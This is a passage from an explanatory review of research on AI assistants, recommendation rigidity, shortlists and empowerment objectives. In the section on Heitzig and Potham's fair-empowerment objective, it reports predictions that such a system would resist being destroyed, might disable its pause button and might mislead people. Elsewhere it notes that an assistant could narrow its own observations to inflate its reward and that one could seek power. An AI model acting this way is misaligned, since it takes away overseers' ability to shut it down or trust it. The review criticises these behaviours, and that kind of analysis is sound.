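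The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To calculate it, we divide each option's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each by the option's new probability. The divergence is measured in *nats*. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if an option that used to be rare has become common.

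Suppose a model recommends option B 90 percent of the time and option A 10 percent. To reverse its preference, a company has to push B below 50 percent. The distance to that point is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The distance is about 1.61 nats if the model starts at 99 percent and about 2.76 nats if it starts at 99.9 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent makes A ten times rarer and more than triples the distance.

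These thresholds show only how far a model would have to move. Companies that use a vendor's model can't observe how far it can move, so Park tested whether models reversed.

### Park's experiments

Park wrote 20 business scenarios with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the contamination (A) or stop and find the source (B). In every scenario, B was the option Park expected *alignment training* to favor. Developers use this training to make a model follow values such as safety and honesty.

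Each model had to answer every scenario with a single letter, 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures to choose A: shareholders demanding cost cuts, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favored B without pressure chose B less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it favored B without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
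|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Training made the Llama model favor B more often and reverse less. But training also taught it to follow instructions, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the developer's values. The high reversal rate before training is also weak evidence of useful flexibility. In the ten scenarios where the model favored B before training, it chose B only 58 percent of the time on average, so chance alone could sometimes bring that share below half.

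Without pressure, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose B every time, but under pressure GPT-5-mini reversed its choice far more often. A company therefore can't tell how hard a recommendation will be to change just from how consistently the model gives it.

Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the experiment didn't really test that claim. The prompts were deliberately simple, and none of the pressures added facts that made A a safer choice. For example, nobody told the models that the contamination readings came from a faulty sensor. The single-letter format also ruled out a compromise or a request for more information.

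Managers could see both options because both were in the prompt, but they often couldn't get the models to recommend A. This matters most if the company lets the model decide, or if only its recommendation reaches the person in charge.

In a second study, Park had the two Llama versions rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69 percent of rankings and customers first in 8 percent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 percent and customers first in 42 percent.

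Training changed which groups came first but hardly made the priorities more equal. Park gave five points to the top group, four to the next and so on, then measured how far the average shares were from equal. The score was 0.316 before training and 0.300 after, out of a possible 0.4. Park didn't test whether a company could change the order by stating its own priorities, so the study shows the model's default rankings, not the range it can give.

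### Is the rigidity a form of protection?

Developers deliberately make some recommendations hard to change. For example, if contamination is rising, advice to stop production shouldn't depend on how impatient the shareholders are. None of the three trained models reversed its recommendation in any scenario about physical safety or honesty, which fits this explanation.

More flexibility can also harm people outside the company, even if it produces a recommendation the company might want. Without pressure, GPT-5-mini always recommended a safeguard for customers, which was to renew subscriptions automatically only if they opted in. Under each of the three pressures, it recommended keeping automatic renewal as the default, with the cancellation policy in small print, at least 94 percent of the time.

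Other cases of rigidity are harder to defend as protection. In all 200 of its answers to that scenario, including the 50 in which the company was close to bankruptcy, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended requiring suppliers to disclose their emissions, though sensible companies could disagree about whether to do so.

Park's measure uses only the probabilities of a model's recommendations, so it can't distinguish protection from unhelpful rigidity. Lowering the probability of a recommendation from 99 to 50 percent takes 1.61 nats, whether the recommendation is to stop contaminated food or to collect emissions data. Park acknowledges that safety and flexibility draw on the same "deviation budget", so tightening it to block harmful advice also blocks some legitimate advice.

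A model's reluctance to change its advice can protect people or block justified changes. To tell which is happening, someone would have to judge which reversals are justified, then test the model with good reasons as well as pressure. Suppose the model has advised a company about contamination readings. If it changes its advice when a faulty sensor explains the readings, but not when shareholders complain, its rigidity is protecting people. If it keeps the same advice in both cases, the company can't get a recommendation that the facts support.

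## When does a shorter list of options help?

The best-known argument for shorter lists comes from an experiment in an upscale grocery store. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes how Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3 percent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw six. Psychologists call it *choice overload* when extra options, beyond some number, make people less likely to choose anything or less satisfied with what they chose.

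Later attempts to repeat the result failed, including one with jam in a German supermarket and others with chocolates and jelly beans. When Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 people, the average effect of a larger assortment was almost zero, though results varied widely. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 people and found overload once it accounted for four conditions. Overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort.

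Some overload could also occur even when the average effect is zero. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that a larger assortment is more likely to contain something a shopper wants, so fewer people should leave without buying. If the same share of people buy from 6 jams as from 24, the larger display may still have discouraged some people from buying.

Newer experiments also give conflicting results. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a large field experiment in which interested shoppers were most likely to buy when they had two options. But Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, found that people giving real money to British charities donated more and had a better experience when they had more charities to choose from. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*,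 people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more likely to do one, and more satisfied with their decision, than people given a single exercise.

Fewer options are therefore not always better. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know well, which is when overload is most likely, but the assistant may be able to help without removing any options. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models a person who wants to avoid regret and stops searching because they fear starting with the wrong options. A recommendation can give that person a place to start while leaving the rest of the list available.

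### How long should the list be?

Checking options takes effort, and so does telling an assistant what you want. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. A user describes their preferences, more or less precisely, and the assistant replies with a list from which the user picks the best match. The user's payoff is:

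payoff = match of the best item − cost of searching the list − cost of describing preferences

The search cost grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 5 products to 10 adds as much to it as going from 10 to 20. Suppose the best matches on lists of 1, 5 and 20 products score 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, and the search cost is 0.05 times the natural logarithm of the length. Subtracting search costs of 0, 0.08 and 0.15 leaves 0.50, 0.62 and 0.60, before accounting for the cost of describing preferences. The list of five is the best of the three because the next 15 products improve the match by 0.05 but add 0.07 to the search cost.

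Longer lists make up for what the user doesn't say. Someone shopping for headphones might not mention price, style or size. If each has three possible values, the assistant needs 27 products to cover every combination, but only nine if the user gives a price range. In the model, users should say more when lists are tiring to search, and should get longer lists when their preferences are hard to describe.

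For a product where 15 separate features matter, Dong and colleagues report that the best list has 15 options, under costs they consider plausible. But their quoted growth rate of 0.15 per feature gives only about nine options (*e* to the power of 0.15 × 15 is 9.5), so the 15-option figure is at most a rough guide.

These results are for an assistant that draws products at random from its beliefs about what the user might like. A more carefully designed assistant would stay closer to what the user said. With such an assistant, when many features matter, the user does best either to describe their preferences well and get a single recommendation or to describe nothing and search a long list, whichever takes less effort.

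The model includes only the match and the effort, so it leaves out any value people place on having a choice. It also assumes that users recognize the best item on the list and that the assistant has no interests of its own, such as selling a particular brand.

### Removing the weaker options

Shortening a list can also prevent mistakes. When an AI only gives advice, people have to judge when to trust it, and they sometimes reject good advice and follow bad advice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that avoids this problem by selecting a shortlist of actions, called the *action set*, from which the person must choose.

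The AI first scores every possible action on a scale where the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The system then keeps every action that scores within a margin, ε (epsilon), of the best. Suppose three actions score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.60 and the rest score lower. With a margin of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.90, so the first two remain and the person chooses between them. With a margin of 0, only the top-scoring action remains. With a margin of 1, every action remains and the person decides without help.

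Before applying the cutoff, the system adds a small random boost to every score except the best. Without the boost, the action that scores 0.95 would join the shortlist only once the margin reached 0.05. With the boost used in the experiment, it joins about 5 percent of the time at a margin of 0.03, 32 percent at 0.04 and always at 0.05. People's average results therefore change gradually with the margin, so testing one margin also gives information about nearby ones.

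To find the best margin, the researchers use a *bandit algorithm*, a method for choosing among options whose average results are unknown by trying them repeatedly. Here, each option is a margin, and each trial is one game that a person plays with it. The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the middle of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any half whose average result is too far below the best, splits each remaining part in half, and tests the new midpoints with more games. It repeats this until it has used all the games available.

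### The wildfire experiment

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten games of fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the other burning tiles could spread fire to their neighbors. The system faded the tiles the player could not choose. A neural network trained to play the game scored the tiles, and it played much better than people did on their own.

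With the best margin, people's average result was 29.65 percent better than that of people playing without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI's. The result depends on how many tiles catch fire, so they lost roughly 30 percent fewer tiles than people without help. Margins of about 0.08 to 0.12 worked best. At those margins, the system removed most of the actions the AI rated poorly but let people choose when the top scores were close.

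A person choosing from the AI's shorter list can do better than either the person or the AI alone because the two make different mistakes. The list leaves out options the AI scores as clearly bad, so people can't choose them. People can improve on the AI when it ranks two good actions in the wrong order, which is most likely when the actions' scores are close. They may also have information the AI lacks, as when a doctor learns something from talking to a patient that isn't in the data. In the wildfire game, the AI scored the tiles using the state of the forest, so people probably improved on it by judging the same information differently.

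A margin of 0 essentially reproduces the AI's choices and a margin of 1 reproduces the person's. The best margin should therefore do at least as well on average as either alone, but only if the test games resemble the decisions people will later face.

The 2.31 percent advantage over the AI is less certain than the improvement over people. The researchers compared many margins and reported the best, which can exaggerate its advantage, although several margins beat the AI. They also tested the bandit algorithm on results drawn from games people had already played. The run they show in detail allowed 30,000 draws, almost twice the 16,000 games in the experiment, so finding the best margin this way could require many games with real people. A simple game can't show how well the system would work in an emergency.

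### When the shortlist leaves out the right answer

A system can improve people's decisions on average but make some of them worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tasks such as diagnosis, where an AI narrows the possible answers to a shortlist called a *prediction set*. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a person would have got a case right alone but gets it wrong with the system.

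Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients and would get 60 right alone. With the shortlist, the doctor gets 20 of the other 40 right but gets 5 of the original 60 wrong.

| | Right with the shortlist | Wrong with the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 55 | 5 |
| **Wrong alone** | 20 | 20 |

The doctor now gets 75 cases right instead of 60, but the system has harmed 5 patients, so the rate of counterfactual harm is 5 percent. Another system might also reach 75 by gaining 15 cases and losing none, which would harm no one. Comparing accuracy alone would not show this difference.

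The harm a shortlist causes is hard to measure because the same doctor can't diagnose the same patient both with and without it under identical conditions, so researchers have to assume something about how people use shortlists. The stronger of two assumptions is that a person who would find the right answer on a longer list would also find it on any shorter list that includes it. Under this assumption, a shortlist causes harm only when it leaves out the right answer and the person would have chosen that answer without the shortlist. Researchers can count these cases from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system. But they can't test the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list.

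The weaker assumption is that people are, on average, at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that includes the right answer. Researchers can test this by giving different people different lists, but it only lets them calculate a range for the harm. Suppose the doctor's shortlists include the right answer for 85 of the 100 patients, 55 whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone and 30 whom the doctor would not. Under the weaker assumption, the doctor would still diagnose at least 55 of the 85 correctly, but not necessarily the same 55. As many as 30 patients could lose a correct diagnosis while 30 others gain one. Another 5 patients lose a correct diagnosis because their shortlist left out the right answer, so the harm rate is between 5 and 35 percent. Straitouri and colleagues often found similarly wide ranges in their data.

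### Putting a cap on harm

Designers can limit harm by making the shortlist longer. The 2024 system has a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how probable the AI must rate an answer to include it in the list. The list contains only the AI's top answer at 0 and every answer at 1.

To choose the setting, designers need a sample of cases with known right answers and people's unaided attempts at them. They count the cases in which the person was right but the shortlist would have left out the right answer. They then loosen the setting until (count + 1) / (number of cases + 1) is no higher than the cap. With 199 cases and a cap of 5 percent, the count can be at most 9, because (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) is 5 percent. With a cap of 1 percent, it can be at most 1. Adding one allows for the next case, which the designers haven't seen.

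This method, called *conformal risk control*, keeps the expected harm at or below the cap if the stronger assumption holds and new cases resemble the sample. Designers can also set a cap using the weaker assumption, but they must then rule out some settings that may be safe.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on distorted photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. They used one dataset of answers from 145 people working alone and another from 2,751 people using shortlists. Every setting below 1 caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused harm above 1 percent, so a designer who wanted to cap harm at that level would have to accept lower accuracy. A shorter list removes more of the wrong answers that might mislead people, but it also leaves out the right one more often.

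The cap limits only the average. It counts every mistake equally, whether a doctor overlooks a rash or a melanoma, and the harm could fall mostly on one group of patients.

Both systems are limited mainly by their need for a clear measure of success. The wildfire game has a score, and each photograph has a correct label. Without such a measure, designers can't tune the margin or count the cases where a shorter list does harm, so these methods don't directly apply to decisions such as which career to pursue, where people can reasonably disagree about the best option.

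### How restricted people feel

A shortlist can have drawbacks even if it always includes the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that restricting people's choices can make them feel less autonomous and find a task less meaningful, even if they perform better. The evidence comes from an experiment in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of that paper, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiment in detail.

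The experiment asked 274 people to watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies, such as strong wind or a low battery. After each video, they saw six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, they could select all six actions or only four, two or one, with the rest grayed out. The researchers simulated the AI that did this and made sure that it never removed the right action. (In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so the researchers left it out of the accuracy scores.)

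People who could select only one action made more correct decisions than every other group, and made them faster. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. Having two actions seems to have been enough to avoid most of the loss of felt autonomy, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

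The difference in felt autonomy grew during the session. After the first emergency, people with six actions rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one. After the ninth, they rated it 0.88 points higher. The gap in how meaningful they found the task grew from 0.31 to 0.71 points. The study took about 40 minutes, so it can't show whether the gaps would keep growing over months of work or people would get used to the restriction.

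The gain in accuracy was almost guaranteed, since people with one action could fail only by not clicking in time. A real AI would sometimes gray out the right action, and people with a single option could not correct the mistake. In the wildfire game, where the AI was imperfect, people did better with a few options than the AI did alone.

The study's design also partly guaranteed the result for autonomy. One of the two questions that measured it asked whether the available actions restricted people so much that they could hardly make their own decisions, and people with a single button were almost bound to agree. The drop in meaning is more informative because the questions that measured it asked only whether the work felt important and meaningful. The restriction had no clear effect on how much fun people had.

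Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous made more correct decisions, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues suggest that autonomy may matter for performance. But participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they rated their autonomy, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

People may also turn down help that leaves them too little control. Park and colleagues asked 121 people whether they would use any of three AI advisers for tasks such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. People rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and participants could not see what the advisers would do in the new tasks, which may have made them more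 cautious.

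## Can an assistant be trained to keep people's options open?

The shortlists that Straitouri and colleagues tested need a score or a correct answer, and most everyday decisions have neither. Some researchers therefore train assistants to help people without knowing what those people want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could guess where the person is going and carry them there. It could instead move the objects out of the way, which helps with any destination at the far end and leaves the choice to the person.

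### Measuring a person's influence

A robot that clears the hallway increases the person's *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest possible *mutual information* between a person's actions and the state of the world some time later. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so:

empowerment = largest possible value of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the actions)]

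H is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for restaurants and films. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the *bit*.

Suppose a person can walk through four doors into four different rooms and picks a door at random. An observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where the person will be before seeing the choice, and none after seeing it, so the person's empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With eight rooms, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

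Extra options increase a person's empowerment only if they let the person reach somewhere new. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two that the person can fit through and that lead to different places.

Places that a person reaches only by luck don't count either. If an elevator goes to one of four floors at random, whichever button the person presses, all four floors are reachable but the person's empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If a two-floor elevator goes to the chosen floor 90 percent of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

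### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues trained their assistant by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Part of the reward was the person's estimated empowerment. In one test, four blocks surrounded a simulated person who wanted to reach a particular square on a grid. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it didn't know which square the person wanted. The researchers compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the square from the person's movements.

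| Assistant | Person reached the square | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but people took longer to reach the square. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better when the possible goals are few and known.

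They also asked 20 people to play a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A program that couldn't see the flags helped with the controls and sometimes overrode the player. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the program simulated ten random continuations from each position and earned a bonus if the craft ended up in widely different places. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this program and 17 percent with one trained without the bonus. They also rated their control over the craft higher on average, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

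When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the program kept the craft hovering and stopped players from landing, even though they wanted to. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, and landing gives up those possibilities.

Du and colleagues' shortcut works poorly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a learned estimate. Their program estimates the probability of an outcome twice, once taking the person's current action into account and once without it. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If a person heads for the kitchen and the program gives that outcome a probability of 1 with the action and 1/4 without it, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the action makes no difference to the prediction, the reward is zero.

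The researchers call the average of this quantity *effective empowerment*. Unlike the original measure, it depends on what people actually do rather than what they could do. Someone who can go through any of four doors but always takes the one to the kitchen has 2 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because their choice is completely predictable. An assistant trained this way would therefore earn little reward for keeping open a door that a person never uses, even if the person would be sorry to find it locked.

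Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook instead of real people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant helped the cook earn 91 points on average, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. There, their assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice of pot more influence, but a cook in a hurry might have preferred help with the fuller pot.

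Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well people do on average across all possible goals. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals cluster around things like food, companionship and money, so an assistant could raise this average without helping much with what people usually want.

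### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well and then goes wrong because it relies on a mistaken guess about what the programmer wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer. Their method creates each training example in four steps:

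1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the probability of the next fragment of the program, then of the next two fragments together, then three, and so on.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is still above a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation.

Suppose the next four fragments have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30, each given the text before it. Multiplying them in turn gives 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three fragments and leave the fourth to the programmer.

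The method needs no ratings from people. Even the programs came from a language model, which attempted 4,138 problems from programming competitions.

Ellis and colleagues can use predictability in place of empowerment because a fragment's influence on the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about what the fragment will be. Predictable text therefore has little influence, but unpredictable text may have little too. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may stop at trivial choices as well as important ones.

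In simulations on 554 problems, a second language model played the programmer. On average, it succeeded nearly three times as often (192 percent more) with this assistant as with one trained on the same programs without the stopping rule.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One used the new method, and the other was the same underlying model without the extra training, limited to 20 fragments per suggestion.

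| | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants preferred the new assistant, which interrupted them less and left them less to fix. Stopping at decisions may not be the reason, since the assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions and had been trained on competition problems. The threshold for continuing was about 80 percent in the simulations but about 6 percent in the study with people, because participants in a pilot liked the lower threshold better. The assistant people preferred was therefore much more likely to continue past an uncertain point than the one in the simulations.

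Competition problems also come with a fixed task and tests that show whether the code works. A person writing an essay or planning a career has to decide what the task is, and nobody has shown that this method can find the important decisions in that kind of work.

### Sharing power among many people

The methods above help one person at a time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for an AI system that affects many people. The objective has not yet been tested in experiments.

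Heitzig and Potham measure power by the goals a person could achieve, where a goal is any condition the person might want the world to meet. The system doesn't estimate which goals people actually have. For each possible goal, it estimates the person's chance of success if they tried, allowing for mistakes and reducing the chance slightly for every step of delay. With the setting Heitzig and Potham recommend, a person's power is:

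power = log₂(sum of the squared chances)

Someone who could achieve any one of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as the person with four rooms. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the squared chances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more, so two certain goals give 1 bit, more than four goals with a 50% chance each.

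The next step combines the power of different people. In the simplest version, the system calculates 2 to the power of minus each person's bits, adds up the results, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign:

combined power = −log₂(sum of 2^(−power) over all people)

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, their combined power is 0.68 bits. If one has 4 and the other has none, it is −0.09. The individual amounts add up to 4 bits in every case, but combined power is highest when they are equal. Designers can adjust the formula to give more weight to equality. At one setting, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 lowers combined power even if seven others go from 1 bit each to unlimited power.

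The system combines power over time and across possible futures in a similar way. Periods when people have very little power lower the score the most, and later periods count somewhat less than earlier ones. The system usually chooses high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the score may leave out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham predict that this system would keep menus to a manageable length, because people make more mistakes with long ones. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. Their chance of getting it is 10/11 from a menu of two, 10/18 from nine and 10/39 from thirty. Squaring each chance and multiplying by the number of options gives 1.65, 2.78 and 1.97. No other menu length gives a higher result than nine. Heitzig and Potham say that a system that maximized the original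 form of empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

The system would also ask people to confirm an order it can't undo. If people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time and delay does them little harm, it would ask once and then obey. It would commit in advance to how it will respond so people can plan, and it would usually follow social norms.

Other predictions are more worrying. The system would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently take power away from those who rely on its help. If it expected people to pause it often, it might disable the pause button. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them achieve their goals.

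Heitzig and Potham reply that the system would do these things only when they increased people's combined power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. That is a weak defense, because they also warn that their measure of that power will almost certainly miss important aspects of it. People need to be able to shut the system down in case the measure is wrong. They do suggest a penalty to discourage the system from misleading people about one another.

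### Should an assistant maximize options?

People often have good reasons to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer choices of where to go on vacation after having a child. An assistant that maximized the family's influence over the future might discourage them from having the child. Myers and colleagues call this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of their approach, and they don't solve it.

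Under Heitzig and Potham's theory, their system would eventually carry out an irreversible request, because a person who could never make an irreversible choice would be unable to achieve any goal that requires one. But it would still have a reason to delay, since people can still choose either way until they act. Checking once before deleting a folder is helpful, but a couple who have decided to have a child may not want an assistant to keep asking whether they are sure.

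Du and colleagues, like Heitzig and Potham, suggest that combining empowerment with some knowledge of people's goals could help. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the system starts by weighting all possible goals equally, then gives more weight to those a person seems to have. The couple's wish for a child could then outweigh a hundred vacation destinations. The system again risks guessing wrong, but its mistakes should be less damaging than those of a system that commits to a single guess, because it still gives every other goal some weight.

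Giving one person more power can take it from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to organize their work. They tested for this problem in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes to increase the user's empowerment. In 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

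The percentages don't show how often this would happen in an office, since the researchers designed the grids to reveal the problem and the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in the same layout, so the loss is at least partly avoidable. Heitzig and Potham's formula is one way to avoid it because it counts the bystander's power as well as the user's. But a manager might not want to pay for an assistant that sometimes leaves the last meeting room for somebody else.

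Myers and colleagues point out that someone has to decide whose empowerment to increase, and that reversing the sign in the formula would create a tool for weakening political opponents. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general. They argue that their method avoids this risk because it focuses on helping people.

An assistant might also raise its estimate of a person's influence without helping them. Myers and colleagues assume in their method that the assistant and the person observe the same things, and warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations could exploit this assumption. For example, a robot could point its camera at the one lamp that a person keeps switching on and off. The person's actions would then account for nearly every change the robot sees, though the person would have no more control over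 the room than before. Myers and colleagues advise care in such cases but offer no specific safeguard.

Finally, being able to reach more states isn't necessarily better. Sen's option of being beheaded at dawn adds to a simple count of reachable states, just as it added to a count of options. A person who can put a chair in any of 1,000 places has about 10 bits of empowerment, which is more than the roughly 9 bits that come from being able to enter any of 500 careers. The formula treats any two distinguishable states as equally different, which is the same problem as with the red and blue cars.

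Heitzig and Potham's measure handles the execution better because it includes the power a person would lose afterward. Their system would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected that they most probably wouldn't. The chair is harder. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list with many versions of one goal and few of another could distort the results, and they suggest treating each possible state of the world as a goal instead. But then the result depends on how detailed the system's model of the world is, and a model that records the exact position of every chair would still give chairs too much weight.

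### What developers say they want

AI companies have also made supporting people's choices a stated aim, though they describe it in words, not as a formula. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also added default behaviors for supporting human agency.

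The new Model Spec, however, is based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer. Empowerment methods are designed to avoid this kind of inference, so OpenAI's approach is closer to the combined systems that Du and colleagues and Heitzig and Potham suggest. This approach could help a couple who want a child, but it could also lead a model to leave out options that don't fit its inferences about the user.

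OpenAI also uses autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. This protects a person's right to direct the model, but it doesn't require the model to mention alternatives. For example, a model can fully follow an instruction to book a particular hotel without suggesting any others.

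It is unclear how much the update will change. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions in detail and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

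In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on AI and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, highlights a related aim, that Claude should present balanced perspectives instead of arguing for one. Balance addresses a part of the problem that empowerment leaves out, since a person may have every option open and still choose from a narrow set because an assistant has described only one of them well.

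According to the same commentary, many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy, and Anthropic admits its framework isn't fully neutral. Someone who wants to follow their parents' advice about a career may not welcome an assistant that keeps suggesting they decide alone. Researchers have begun to use real conversations to study whether assistants live up to these aims, as in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

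## Which measures tell helpful narrowing from a loss of autonomy?

An assistant that cuts forty hotels to three may save a traveler an evening of reading, or it may hide the one hotel they would have loved. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what autonomy requires and then find a measure that differs between them.

### What autonomy requires of a set of options

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Davradou and Wood (2000) summarize it in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, an autonomous person needs appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which is roughly freedom from other people's coercion and manipulation. An assistant could affect any of these by weakening a skill the person needs for making decisions, leaving out options, or steering the person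 toward somebody else's goals.

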